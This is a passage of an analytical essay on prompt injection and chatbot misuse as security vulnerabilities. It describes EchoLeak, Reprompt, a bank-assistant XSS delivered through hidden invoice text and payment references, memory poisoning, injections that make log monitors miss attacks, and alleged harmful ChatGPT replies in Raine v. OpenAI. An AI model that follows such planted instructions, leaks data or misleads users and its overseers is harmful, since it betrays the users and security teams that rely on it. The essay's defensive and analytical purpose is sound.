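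Tenable's agent changed a price in the company's records, whereas the Chevrolet chatbot only wrote a sentence. Nobody has reported that the chatbot could complete a sale or alter a price. The dealer would have lost money only if it had chosen to honour the offer or a court had enforced it, and a court would probably have had little sympathy for a buyer who told the chatbot what to say.

Hinojosa argues that businesses should generally be bound by what their chatbots promise, because customers can't tell which promises the company has authorized. That rule is fair to customers who ask an ordinary question and believe the answer, but the argument for it is less persuasive when someone has spent an hour repeatedly pressing the chatbot for a promise.

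An operator can also lose money without an attacker. The Drive describes how BMW Toronto's chatbot mistakenly offered a customer C$27,162.79 for his used car. He hadn't tricked it and didn't know it was a chatbot. UCDA, an association of Ontario car dealers, thinks the dealership had good legal defences but honoured the offer to limit bad publicity. The mistake cost the dealership money, but nobody bypassed a safeguard, so a financial loss alone isn't enough to show a security flaw.

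### Free access to a paid model

Visitors to the Watsonville site also used the chatbot to write programs, including one for solving fluid-flow equations. Each answer presumably cost somebody a little money, since companies usually pay for a model according to how much text it processes.

In The Autopian's *There Were More Than 3,000+ Attempts To Hack Dealership's AI Chatbot*, Fullpath says the chatbot stopped all of those attempts and never shared dealership data. If the screenshots are genuine, the first claim is hard to reconcile with them. But Business Insider looked at some of the logs and found that the chatbot often refused silly requests, according to a copy of its report in the AI Incident Database.

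A more ambitious version appeared in 2026. In March, developers noticed that Pepper, the restaurant chain Chipotle's ordering assistant, would also write code. Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* explains that Maksim Soltan worked out how Pepper's chat page communicated with its server. Rob Dezendorf then connected Pepper to OpenCode, a coding program, so that people could use it without visiting Chipotle's site. He also published instructions for doing the same with other large companies' chatbots. Chipotle changed its product to block the connection, and had not sued when Gizmodo published the article.

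Lawyers told Gizmodo that a charge under the main American computer crime law was unlikely, because the chatbot was free and open to the public. One compared the practice to taking too many free cheese samples at a supermarket. Chipotle might have a claim under its terms of use, but the law professor Yafit Lev-Aritz thought that damages would be hard to calculate and that the project had no meaningful effect on Chipotle's costs. She saw more legal risk in Dezendorf's invitation for others to copy the method.

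*Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines this practice on a larger scale. It identifies 513 open-source projects that turn free access to AI products into a service other programs can use, 93% of them created in 2026. Chipotle's assistant is an unusual target, as about half the projects use at least one of DeepSeek, Gemini, Qwen and ChatGPT. Most projects are obscure, with a median of one star on GitHub, the site that hosts them. The researchers did not measure how much the projects cost the companies, so the number of projects is weak evidence of the size of the losses.

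### Flaw, breach of terms or business cost?

Hou and colleagues treat a company's computing capacity as a resource that security should protect. The companies object to this kind of use. Of the 62 services whose terms the researchers could read, 58 explicitly ban at least one of the practices involved, such as automated access, sharing accounts or passing the service on to others.

But violating the terms of use isn't always a security problem. Someone who lends a friend their newspaper password breaks the newspaper's terms without revealing a vulnerability in its website. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) uses the broader term "misuse" for any use that violates an application's intended purpose, its policies or the law. Asking Pepper a coding question and booking the $0 trip are both misuse in this sense, but only the $0 trip required the agent to do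 something the user had no right to do.

*AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026) calls free use of support chatbots "essentially a form of prompt injection attack". That is true only if the user has to overcome an instruction. If an operator never told its chatbot to refuse coding questions, a visitor who asks one has only found that the chatbot answers more than the operator intended. Even with such an instruction, the visitor gets what the operator offers everyone, an answer to a typed message, though on the wrong subject. Such use looks like a business cost, and perhaps a breach of terms.

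The case for a security flaw is stronger when users evade a limit that the operator's server enforces. Hou and colleagues traced 1,588 routes by which the projects obtain free answers, and 304 of them can choose or rotate between accounts. One project checks which account has free allowance left and sends the next request through it. No account receives more than the company promised it, but one person can receive many people's share because the server fails to enforce the limit on each person. Companies often treat this as fraud. At Kilo Code, which makes a coding assistant, attackers created thousands of accounts to claim free credits and then sold the accounts or the access.

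The amount of use also matters. Suppose a coding answer costs the operator two cents. A visitor who asks five questions costs it ten cents, which is hardly worth an engineer's time. A thousand people whose coding programs each send 500 requests a day would cost it $10,000 a day. Security specialists call a deliberate attempt to run up such a bill a "denial of wallet" attack.

*This problem might not need a solution* (2026) suggests that companies may do best to ignore freeloaders and focus on serving customers. This is sensible for occasional questions, because the defences can also make the service worse for customers. A cap on answer length, for example, may cut off a customer with a complicated problem.

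Ignoring heavy use is riskier for small operators, many of whom have a fixed budget for the model. When Kaya and colleagues checked a random sample of websites, 13 of the 162 visible chatbots were down because their operators' OpenAI quotas had run out. Nobody knows whether freeloaders contributed, and ordinary customers may have used up the quotas. But if freeloaders do exhaust a shop's quota, the shop suffers a loss of availability that also affects its customers, who can no longer use the chatbot. A server-enforced limit on each visitor's use would make this harder without requiring the model to judge which questions are about shopping.

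## A bank's assistant: when someone else supplies the text

A customer who books a $0 trip attacks the operator, but in a case from July 2026, the attack at first seemed to affect only the attacker. Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes how a researcher at the security firm tried out the new AI assistant of the firm's business bank, which the post doesn't name. The assistant could look up a customer's data and start actions such as adding a payee.

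### A payee with code in its name

The researcher asked the assistant to add a payee whose name contained HTML. The assistant repeated the name in its reply, and the bank's web page treated the HTML as part of the page instead of displaying it as text. Something blocked the best-known way of running a script this way, but a less common method from a public list worked. The first script ran within two minutes.

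Making the script useful to an attacker took longer. The final version loaded more code from an outside server, requested the customer's email address from the bank's systems and sent it out. The researcher took nothing more sensitive, but the script ran inside a logged-in banking session and could make the same requests as the customer. The page also lacked a content security policy, which tells the browser which sites a page may load code from or contact. According to Positive Security, the only remaining obstacle to emptying the account was multi-factor authentication, in which the bank asks for a second proof of identity. The firm had control of a session but didn't try to get past this check, so it didn't show that an attacker could steal money.

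So far this was mostly self-XSS, like Eurostar's HTML flaw, because customers would have had to paste the harmful text themselves. However, the bank's system automatically forwarded one of the test conversations to a human support agent. If the agent's software had the same flaw, the script would have run in the agent's browser, but the researchers did not test this.

### The invoice and the payment reference

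The researchers then looked for text that the assistant would read but that came from someone other than the customer. Businesses regularly receive invoices from other companies, and a bank's assistant is a convenient way to process them. Anyone who knows a company's account number can also send it a small payment with a message attached.

For the first route, they made a PDF invoice containing white text on a white background, which a person wouldn't see but the model would read. When a customer uploaded the invoice and asked the assistant to add the payee, the script ran. The hidden text also politely asked for the payee's unusual name to appear in full so that somebody could verify it, because a blunt order to the AI was more likely to set off the bank's safeguards.

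The payment route was harder. SEPA, the European system for transfers in euros, limits a payment reference to 140 characters and forbids the angle brackets that HTML needs. On an ordinary website, these restrictions would probably have prevented the attack. The researchers got around them by describing the forbidden characters in words, splitting the text between two one-cent transfers, and relying on the model to decode and join the pieces.

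| Who wrote the harmful text | What the customer did | What the researchers showed |
|---|---|---|
| The customer | Typed or pasted it into the chat | The script ran and sent out the customer's email address |
| The sender of an invoice | Uploaded the PDF and asked the assistant to add the payee | The script ran in the customer's session |
| The sender of two small payments | Asked about transactions, repeating some of the attacker's instructions | The script ran, but with help from the customer's prompt |

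The last row needs that qualification because the researchers were using their company's real account and didn't want to send many suspicious payments. Their video therefore shows that a stranger's text could pass through the payment system and run as a script. It doesn't show that an innocent question could trigger the attack, although the post says that asking for the month's transactions could.

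A test by Blue41, a company that sells monitoring for AI agents, makes that claim more plausible. The company sent €0.02 to a customer of an unnamed European bank, with instructions in the payment description. When the customer asked a routine question about recent transactions, the bank's assistant displayed a phishing message that looked like a request from the bank to log in again, even though no script ran.

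### "Scoped only to your user"

Positive Security reported the flaw on 13 July and sent a reminder two days later. The bank replied to the reminder within nine minutes and announced a fix about two and a half hours after that. When the researchers retested, the page seemed to display any HTML in the assistant's replies as plain text. That change blocked all three routes, because each needed the page to run the script.

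The bank initially misclassified the finding as "scoped only to your user", meaning that a customer couldn't use it against anyone else. Each attack would run the script in just one customer's session, but the bank had overlooked that someone other than that customer could have put it there. The bank accepted the correction once the researchers explained this.

The flaw in the page is the same in the first test and the invoice case, but the answers to Chen's three questions are different. In the first test, the attacker and the victim were the same person. In the invoice case, the attacker is the invoice's sender, the victim is the customer, and the attacker has gained control of the customer's session.

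This difference can greatly change a severity rating. For ordinary online services, Microsoft rates self-XSS as Low and gives XSS that can steal a login session without any action by the victim as an example of Critical. The bank isn't bound by Microsoft's ratings, but the same mistake in its page could have fallen near either end of that scale.

The assistant could already read invoices, which other people write, before anyone thought of putting a script in one. "Self-XSS" therefore fairly described the researchers' first test, but not the bank's product. Before closing a report as self-XSS, an operator should list everything the model reads and check who can write it.

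The operator should also check who else can open the conversation. Quarkslab, another security firm, got a script to run in its own chat with a client's assistant, but considered this relevant only if the script could reach other people. It then found that the server never checked who owned a conversation, so any logged-in user who opened the conversation's address would load the script. One click by an administrator let the testers take over the whole platform. Donald suspected a similar attack was possible at Eurostar but did not try it.

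### EchoLeak: one victim and no dispute

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business version of the assistant. Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe the attack in *EchoLeak*. An outsider sends an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot, worded as if for a human reader. When the employee later asks Copilot a question about work, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal files, follows the instructions and adds an image to its reply, with confidential details in the image's web address.

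The employee's browser automatically tries to load the image, and that request sends the details to the attacker. Copilot's page blocked images from unknown sites, so the attack went through a Microsoft Teams service that the page allowed. The employee didn't have to click anything and would have seen, at most, what looked like a broken image.

Aim Security, the company that found the flaw, reported it in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing it in May, and both companies published details in June. Goldman reports in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (2025) that Microsoft thanked Aim and said the flaw had not affected any customers. Aim's co-founder thought five months was very slow, but nobody disputed that the flaw was a vulnerability.

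Microsoft created the public record, CVE-2025-32711, and gave the flaw a CVSS 3.1 score of 9.3. NIST's vulnerability database scored it 7.5, according to GCVE (2025). Microsoft's score is higher because the company judged that the damage extended beyond the vulnerable component, which alone would raise the score from 7.5 to 8.6, and because it also counted a Low loss of integrity. Neither score depends on how many people an attack harms, because CVSS doesn't measure that.

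A real EchoLeak attack would probably harm more people than the user, because an employee's mailbox contains the employer's secrets and other people's messages. But the flaw would still count as a vulnerability if the recipient were a self-employed translator whose files concerned nobody else, because a stranger would have stolen those files. When Microsoft asks whether an attack takes "another user's data", it means a user other than the attacker, which includes the translator.

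So the lack of a third-party victim doesn't settle whether something is a vulnerability. EchoLeak involves a third party, but as the attacker. It matters more whether the person harmed also wrote the attack. The customer who pasted a script into their own banking session did, but the translator was harmed by text someone else wrote. The same test works for the $0 trip, where the customer wrote the instruction and the travel company lost the money.

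"Author" here has to mean the person who chose what the text would do, even if someone else typed it. Three kinds of case make this definition harder to apply.

### A user tricked into pasting text

Suppose a fraudster wrote the prompt with the false promise of a discount to make a bank's assistant send them the customer's account details. Even though the customer gave the assistant the text, the fraudster would be the attacker, because they decided what it would do.

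Microsoft's two severity tables seem to treat such a case differently. A pasted script would count as self-XSS and be rated Low. A pasted prompt that stole the same data would be rated Important, because the AI table gives that rating to thefts requiring "some user interaction", which can be read to include pasting a prompt and pressing Enter. The rating would therefore depend on whether the text worked as a script or as an instruction to the model, even though the customer did the same thing in both cases.

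A good argument for the lower rating is that the fraudster has to persuade each victim separately, and somebody who will paste a stranger's code into a banking page might also be persuaded to send money. But Quarkslab found that a prompt could make its client's assistant display an image whose address carried a summary of the user's data to an outside server. A user who pasted a request for an image would have little reason to expect it to send their data anywhere.

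An assistant that sends private data to any site named in a prompt has a vulnerability, even if the victim must paste the prompt themselves. The attacker has to persuade the victim to do that, which is a good reason to rate the vulnerability as less severe.

OpenAI (2026) also distinguishes the attacker from the person using the product. Its Safety Bug Bounty accepts reports in which "attacker text" hijacks "a victim's agent" and makes it leak sensitive information or take a harmful action. The rule doesn't specify how the text must reach the agent, but it requires the attack to work at least half the time. That threshold helps exclude flukes, but it is a poor guide to danger. An email that worked on one recipient in ten would not qualify, yet sending it to a thousand people would still rob about a hundred of them.

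OpenAI set up this programme to include risks that may not meet its criteria for a security vulnerability. A payment from it is therefore evidence that OpenAI takes the harm seriously, but not that it classes the problem as a security vulnerability.

### A link that fills in the prompt

Reprompt, the Copilot flaw that Microsoft fixed in January 2026, required less of the victim. Clicking a link opened Copilot and ran the attacker's prompt "exactly as if the user had manually entered it", according to Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026). The attacker's server then sent further instructions based on Copilot's earlier answers.

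Reprompt is a clearer example than EchoLeak of harm to one person, because it affected the personal version of Copilot and not the business version. Microsoft still thanked Varonis and told SecurityWeek that it had introduced protections. The flaw had no CVE record when iTnews' *Microsoft patches single-click Copilot data stealing attack* covered it. CoSnitch, a similar flaw in the same product, later received one (CVE-2026-24301), according to UNU. Who was harmed doesn't easily explain the difference, since both attacks stole a user's data after one click.

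Reprompt is also hard to classify as direct or indirect injection, because the prompt appeared in the user's own input box but the user never typed it. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a direct injection as one in which the attacker controls the input field, and Reprompt's link gave the attacker that control. A company that excluded all direct injections from its bug bounty, on the assumption that users would only be attacking themselves, could mistakenly reject a report like Reprompt.

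CoSnitch involved two kinds of link. An ordinary link filled in the prompt, but the user still had to press Enter. The other kind had an undocumented addition that made the prompt run as soon as the page opened. Then the user has authored nothing, because clicking a link normally means agreeing only to open a page.

When the user has to press Enter, the case is closer to one where they paste the prompt themselves, because they can read it first, as Varonis sensibly advises. But reading gives little protection against a well-disguised prompt. One that Varonis used in Reprompt looked like a puzzle about identifying a bird, and most of the requests for personal data came later from the attacker's server, so a user could have read every word without knowing what they were agreeing to.

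The required click does lower the severity. SearchLeak, the related flaw in the business version, received a CVSS score of 6.5. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* attributes that score to the click. Adding a click to NIST's rating of EchoLeak would lower it from 7.5 to the same 6.5. This seems reasonable, because requiring a click makes the attack less likely to succeed but doesn't make the victim the attacker.

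### Instructions that stay in memory

Many assistants now save facts and preferences for use in later conversations, so an attack can take effect weeks after it happens. In another part of the CoSnitch research, Varonis put hidden instructions on a web page and asked Copilot to summarise it. Copilot's summary looked normal, but it also saved the instructions in its memory of the user. Changing a password didn't remove them, and they remained until the user found the entry in the settings and deleted it.

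The researchers used this to make Copilot tell a user that a known security flaw posed no risk. By then the malicious page was no longer part of the conversation, and the user might have typed only an honest question. An investigator who read only that conversation would not see an attacker. The assistant may also treat the planted instruction as the user's own preference, because its memory normally contains the user's preferences.

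Companies have already tried to exploit this for advertising. Microsoft's *That helpful “Summarize with AI” button?* describes website buttons that open an assistant with a prompt already filled in. Besides asking for a summary, the prompt tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 such prompts from 31 companies in links sent by email. All were real businesses, including a security vendor. Microsoft counted attempts whether or not they succeeded, and says their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time.

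The victim's loss is less obvious here, since no private data leaves the account and one biased recommendation may do little damage. But the company has changed information stored in someone else's account without permission, which is a loss of integrity under the first half of the CVE definition. This makes it a stronger case than the supplier's brochure, which misleads Copilot in a single summary, while a planted memory can affect every later conversation.

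Vendors' rules don't all cover this clearly. In a November 2024 version of its AI severity table, Microsoft classed influence over a model's output as a "content-related issue", which it assesses separately. A planted recommendation could fall under that heading, or writing to the memory could count as a privileged action on another user's behalf, which Microsoft would rate Important or Critical. Google's bug bounty is more explicit. According to SecurityWeek, it covers attacks that persistently manipulate a victim's AI environment. Nassi, Cohen and Yair also treat permanent memory poisoning as a separate class of threat in their study of attacks on Google's Gemini assistants through emails, calendar invitations and shared documents.

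The same saved sentence can be harmless or malicious depending on how it got there. A user who tells an assistant to always recommend a favourite recipe site has set a preference, even if the advice gets worse as a result. So has one who clicks a button plainly labelled "Remember this site". But if the button offers only a summary and also saves the instruction, the user has agreed only to the summary, and the instruction comes from the site's owner. Assistants could make these cases easier to tell apart by recording where each memory came from and by asking the user before saving anything that arrived through a link or a web page.

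## An email assistant and a log monitor: is the flaw the injection or what it leads to?

The bank's fix stopped the scripts, but it would not stop a model from following instructions in a stranger's invoice. Security researchers disagree about whether the bank fixed the vulnerability or only stopped what it led to.

Joseph Thacker, a bug bounty hunter and former AI engineer, argued for the first description in his essay *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability* (24 November 2025). The title overstates his view, as he immediately concedes that prompt injection can be a vulnerability but says it is "almost never the root cause".

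### Three leaks from one email

Thacker imagines an email assistant much like Willison's Marvin. An attacker's message makes it pass on a summary of the user's recent mail, including a login code. Thacker describes three ways the data could get out.

| How the summary leaves | What the application allows | Thacker's fix |
|---|---|---|
| In the address of an image in the reply | The page loads images automatically | Ask the user first, or load images only from a few trusted sites |
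| In an email to the attacker | The assistant sends mail without asking | Make the user approve outgoing messages |
| In a request to the attacker's website | The assistant opens any web address | Allow no web requests, ask the user first, or open only addresses the user supplied |

The attacker's email could be nearly identical in all three cases, yet fixing one leak leaves the other two open. Thacker infers that the injection is usually a delivery mechanism, and that the vulnerability is whatever the application lets the model do next. He estimates that this is true around 95% of the time, but doesn't base that figure on a count of cases.

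A real email assistant had two of these leaks. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes how the security company got Superhuman's assistant to display an image whose address submitted the user's emails to an attacker's Google Form. One reply leaked parts of more than 40 emails. The assistant could also open any web address, so data could leak that way too. PromptArmor reported its first findings on a Friday night in December 2025. Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features the following Monday and released further fixes over the next five weeks. Willison (2026) traced the image leak to a rule that let the page load images from Google's document site.

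That rule shows how Thacker's first fix can fail. Superhuman already restricted images to trusted sites, but one of those sites accepted data from anyone, much as a Teams service did in EchoLeak. His other fixes can fail too. In PromptArmor's *Notion AI*, the assistant in the note-taking product Notion asked the user to approve an image from an outside site, but only after it had saved the image in the document and the browser had sent the data.

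Anthropic had adopted a version of the last fix for its Claude assistant. Claude could open only addresses that the user had typed, that its search tool had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already opened. Willison describes how Ayush Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer by building a website where Claude spelled them out, following one link for each letter. Anthropic then stopped Claude from following such links.

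These failures make Thacker's fixes look harder than his essay suggests, but they don't weaken his main point. Anthropic's repair blocks Paul's method however an attacker words the instructions, which a line in the system prompt can't guarantee. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT follows the same principle. It restricts outgoing requests that could carry data to an attacker, but OpenAI says it doesn't stop injections from reaching the model.

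"Root cause" is still a slightly misleading term for the route by which data leaves the system. The leak needs hostile text, private data and a route to the attacker, so removing any one would prevent it. Willison recommends removing the route because that usually limits the product least. Thacker's root cause is therefore mostly the best place to intervene, and some systems have no such place.

### The log monitor

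Thacker's main exception is an AI that reads a company's security logs and raises alerts. Attackers write part of those logs, which record details such as the web addresses they request and the usernames they try. An attacker can include text that makes the model ignore the attack. The harm is the model's wrong judgement, so the attack doesn't require data to leave or the model to have tools. Thacker sees no control outside the model that could correct that judgement, so he accepts that the injection is itself the vulnerability.

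He says the only solution would be for a person to review every alert, which would defeat the purpose of the product. Even that wouldn't be enough in the system he describes. An attack the model overlooks produces no alert, so somebody would have to read the logs.

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested this kind of monitor with artificial logs and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They used 120 malicious entries in each test and gave the model no tools. Direct orders to ignore its instructions never made it classify an attack as harmless. False claims of authority, such as a note supposedly from the security team, worked on 68% of attacks when the model had only a basic prompt. Marking the log fields as untrusted data reduced this to 15%.

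Summaries were more vulnerable. Injected text that imitated the end of a log entry and then gave a false verdict distorted 96% of summaries with the basic prompt. It distorted 38% with the defence that worked best on average, which limited the model to prepared wording. With the basic prompt, the researchers counted no explicit "harmless" labels in this test. The model left out the attack or played it down, so a check for that label would have missed nearly every successful injection. Across all the tasks and kinds of injection, the average success rate fell from 26.6% with the basic prompt to 11.8% with the best defence.

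A newer model would probably do better, but the attacker can try again with almost no effort, since the company's own systems will record each attempt and pass it to the model.

Thacker is a little too pessimistic about outside controls, though. Pandey and Bhujang suggest forbidding the model to recommend inaction unless a program can check the evidence for that recommendation. A company could also keep its conventional detection rules and let the model add alerts but never cancel one. An injection could then hide only attacks that the model alone would have noticed, so the company would be no worse protected than before it installed the model.

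The exception may also cover more than 5% of cases. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) points out that controls on an agent's actions don't stop misleading summaries, and that this problem grows as people act on more text from AI. For example, a job applicant might hide an instruction in their CV for the employer's model to approve them. Thacker does allow for other systems that make critical decisions without oversight. But he finds bugs for bounties, and the written rules favour reports of access to data, so he may have seen relatively few cases of models making bad judgements.

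### Miessler and the Pope

Daniel Miessler, a security specialist who had debated the question with Thacker, replied the next day in *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?* (2025). He first gives a fair version of the opposing view, which compares prompt injection to a hose carrying poisoned water into a garden. The hose only delivers the poison, and the vulnerability is that the plants are susceptible to it. Miessler finds this compelling but thinks it leaves out the total risk to the system.

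Miessler compares an application built on a language model to the Pope, who has to walk within reach of thousands of people. An attacker might use poison, a blowgun or a fist, but Miessler counts the closeness itself as a vulnerability, even though the Pope's work requires it. The application likewise has to accept language, any of which may contain hostile instructions. It remains vulnerable even if its owner accepts the risk as part of doing business.

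He also thinks the word "vulnerability" keeps people looking for alternatives. Someone who sees the crowd as a vulnerability might think of using a body double or a hologram. In the same way, seeing the model's confusion as a vulnerability might lead someone to try signing genuine instructions or separating them from data in hardware.

The comparison is less helpful to people who handle vulnerability reports. The Vatican can act on a report of an unguarded gate, but it already knows that the Pope stands near crowds. Miessler's definition covers both, and it resembles NIST's most common wording, which defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone could exploit. Thacker looks for flaws like the unguarded gate, and his method is closer to Chen's question about what the attacker has gained.

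### Can an unfixable flaw be a vulnerability?

Miessler is right that accepting a risk doesn't remove the vulnerability. A hospital might accept the risk of running an old scanner because updating it would break it, but an attacker could still get in. The CVE Program, ISO and NIST all define a vulnerability without requiring that a fix exist.

Thacker's position on this has shifted. In February 2025, he wrote in *how to hack ai apps* that "a vulnerability would have a fix", so he called it only a "flaw" when a carmaker's chatbot agreed to sell a truck for a dollar. Yet the same guide lists the injected log monitor as a vulnerability and says it has no complete fix. By November he agreed with Miessler, at least about the log monitor. He advises its developers to do what they can and accept the risk, but he still calls the injection a vulnerability.

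*There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (2025), a post on the security blog mbgsec, reaches the opposite conclusion. It describes successful injections as "demonstrations" of a risk that vendors chose when they gave an agent its powers. Blocking one prompt protects few people, because somebody will soon find another. The post therefore recommends that researchers publish injections quickly, as they do with malware, and save private disclosure for mistakes in an agent's design.

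This is a reasonable argument about when secrecy helps, but it doesn't show that an unfixable flaw isn't a vulnerability. It also has to be applied carefully, because an injection that works on Superhuman's assistant may reveal a design mistake that Superhuman can fix, and publishing it before the fix would have exposed users' mail.

### How far the SQL comparison goes

Miessler also thinks prompt injection should count as a vulnerability because it mixes instructions with data in much the same way as SQL injection, which everybody calls a vulnerability.

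Prompt injection and SQL injection do have a common cause, which *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) identifies as a lack of separation between instructions and input. The paper also describes important differences. A database carries out an injected command predictably, but a model may or may not comply. The damage from SQL injection mostly stays within the database, while a prompt injection can reach whatever the application has permission to use. The paper treats the injection as the first of seven steps that an attack may involve, which fits Thacker's idea of a delivery mechanism despite the cause it shares with SQL injection.

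Two weeks after the exchange, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called the comparison "dangerous" in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Parameterised queries, which send a database its commands and data separately, can fix SQL injection completely. Language models have no equivalent, so David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix. He warns that developers who expect one may neglect to limit the damage when an injection succeeds.

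He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy" because developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy but can only reduce the risk here. He likes a rule from an online discussion that when a model reads text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, an assistant reading a stranger's email couldn't use tools that its owner would refuse to give the stranger. He says that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. A company that would rely on a log monitor alone should probably take that advice.

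David C also calls prompt injection a class of vulnerability, so his argument doesn't conflict with Miessler's label. Miessler admits in a note that prompt injection is "much worse" than SQL injection because ordinary language has no parameterised queries. David C's argument does give us less reason to expect similar fixes for the two. He is close to Thacker on what developers should do now, since both want firm limits on what a model can do once an injection succeeds.

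Miessler's appeal to consistency also doesn't prove as much as he wants. CWE-89, the entry he cites for SQL injection, describes a type of weakness, and prompt injection already has its own entry. A report of an SQL injection vulnerability normally concerns one badly built query, not the database engine that runs it. It also matters what the attacker gains. A website that teaches SQL may let visitors run any command on a practice database, and a visitor gains nothing by injecting a command there.

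Narisetty and colleagues draw a more useful lesson from SQL injection, where changing the structure worked after recognising hostile text had failed. For agents, they look to controls outside the model. Using a small open model, they tested Progent, which checks each tool request against rules about what the agent may do. It reduced successful attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack they designed to get around it succeeded 2.6% of the time. But the agent also completed fewer of its proper tasks while under attack, 27% instead of 45%. A single attack design on a weak model is limited evidence, but it suggests that Thacker's approach can work and that it can also keep an agent from completing proper tasks.

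### Injecting a chatbot that has no tools

The two views give different answers about the shop's pirate poem. Thacker would look for what harm the application let the model do. It let the model show a poem to the person who had asked for one, so on his view the shop has nothing to fix and there is no vulnerability. In his February guide, he rated the impact of injecting a chatbot without tools as very low. The harm he had in mind was a user being deceived by text they had pasted from elsewhere.

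On Miessler's view, this could be a vulnerability even though it has no present impact, because the model still can't reliably separate the shop's instructions from the user's, and anyone can exploit that. He doesn't discuss such a case, and he might hesitate over this one, because he argues partly that injection adds to a system's overall risk, and a poem adds almost none. But, as with Eurostar's filter, recording the weakness could help if the shop later connected the chatbot to customers' orders. On Thacker's view, the vulnerability would appear at that point, if the order system failed to check who was asking.

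The poem is harmless because the only person relying on it is the user who asked for it, not because no tools were involved. The log monitor that Pandey and Bhujang tested had no tools either, but in real use a security team would rely on answers that an attacker had influenced. To judge an injection that produces only text, an operator needs to know who will act on that text.

### What gets fixed, paid for and counted as a duplicate

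Much of the dispute is about words. Thacker recommends defensive system prompts as well as changes to the application, and Miessler wants security teams to reduce a risk they can't yet remove. Each could accept nearly all of the other's advice on the email assistant. But the label could still affect what a hurried developer does first. A developer given a ticket headed "prompt injection" might start by adding a line to the system prompt. Thacker recommends titles like "data exfiltration via dynamic image rendering", which would make the developer more likely to start with the page that loads the image.

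The two men also largely agree about bounties. Miessler concedes that a bounty programme may need to see a specific attack and its impact, because it exists to deal with specific, acute problems, while a company's security engineers have to consider the whole system. The pirate poem would therefore earn no bounty under either view, even if engineers who shared Miessler's view recorded it as a vulnerability.

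Calling the injection the vulnerability can make a report look like something the company already knows. GitHub at first dismissed an injection report about its version of Copilot as a "known issue" that it couldn't reproduce, then paid $500 for it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*. A company can know that models are open to injection without knowing about a particular way to exploit it. Anthropic had a better reason for not paying Paul, because it said it had already found that specific hole itself.

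The label matters most for duplicates, because a programme normally pays only the first person to report a bug. Thacker complains that some programme managers treat reports as duplicates just because they all mention prompt injection, and that this has cost him and his friends money. He has an obvious interest in the matter, but guidance from the bounty platform Intigriti supports him. In *Duplicate, related or known vulnerability reports*, Intigriti's Anderson advises companies to ask whether fixing the first reported bug would also have fixed the second. By that test, the email assistant's three leaks are three separate bugs.

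Bugcrowd's *Introduction to Bug Bounty Duplicates* applies the same principle to SQL injection. If a researcher finds ten SQL injections that need ten code changes, the company should pay for ten. Miessler's favourite comparison supports Thacker's complaint, because sharing a weakness type doesn't make two reports the same. The principle can also cost researchers money. Ten differently worded emails that leak data through the same image feature are one bug, since one change to that feature would stop them all.

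The log monitor is harder to fit into these rules because it has no underlying fix to count. Bugcrowd doesn't count a blocking filter as a fix for SQL injection, and it recommends a single reward for a flaw that runs through a whole application. By the same reasoning, the operator should pay the first person who shows that the monitor follows instructions in its logs. Later researchers would have to find something new, such as a way to suppress the alerts that the operator's conventional rules produce. Bugcrowd's slogan, "touch the code or make a change, pay the bug", might seem to require a payment every time the operator adjusted its prompt or filter to block a successful wording, but researchers could supply new wordings indefinitely.

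## A user harmed by a chatbot's replies

A trick that affects only the user usually does little damage, like the shop's pirate poem, but the lawsuit Raine v. OpenAI concerns a user who died. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, talked to ChatGPT about suicide for months before he died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, negligence and violations of product safety law. The two sides dispute whether ChatGPT contributed to his death, and their court filings contain allegations rather than findings.

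### What the family alleges

In their *First Amended Complaint*, the Raines allege that ChatGPT became their son Adam's confidant, encouraged his suicidal thinking and gave him harmful instructions. They say OpenAI's own detection system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, yet nothing ended the conversations or alerted his parents. ChatGPT refused requests for copyrighted material outright, which they take as proof that OpenAI could have made it refuse requests about self-harm too.

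Much of the complaint concerns OpenAI's written rules for its models. Guidelines from July 2022 required ChatGPT to refuse to produce self-harm content. In May 2024, just before launching GPT-4o, the model Adam used, OpenAI replaced them with the Model Spec, which instructed the model to give users space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support, and not "change or quit the conversation". According to the family, a February 2025 revision also moved self-harm from the list of disallowed content to a section about taking care in risky situations.

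The 2022 rule, as the family quotes it, covers content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, which is narrower than the ban on any discussion of suicide that they describe. A user who admits to feeling suicidal isn't necessarily asking for such content, and continuing the conversation may be kinder than a flat refusal. The February 2025 rules still prohibited the model from encouraging or enabling self-harm. The family's case seems stronger where they allege that the model broke this rule and that nothing outside the model intervened.

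They also criticise how OpenAI tested GPT-4o. When testers asked one harmful question at a time, the model scored 100% in the category for self-harm instructions. When OpenAI later used multi-turn conversations, the score fell to 73.5%. The later test may also have contained harder requests, so conversation length may not explain the whole drop. On the day the Raines sued, an OpenAI spokesperson acknowledged that safeguards "can sometimes become less reliable in long interactions", as Claims Journal's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in California Teen’s Suicide* (2025) reports. The family calls this explanation a distraction from the rule changes and says that ChatGPT often gave Adam no warning even in a first exchange.

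### OpenAI's answer

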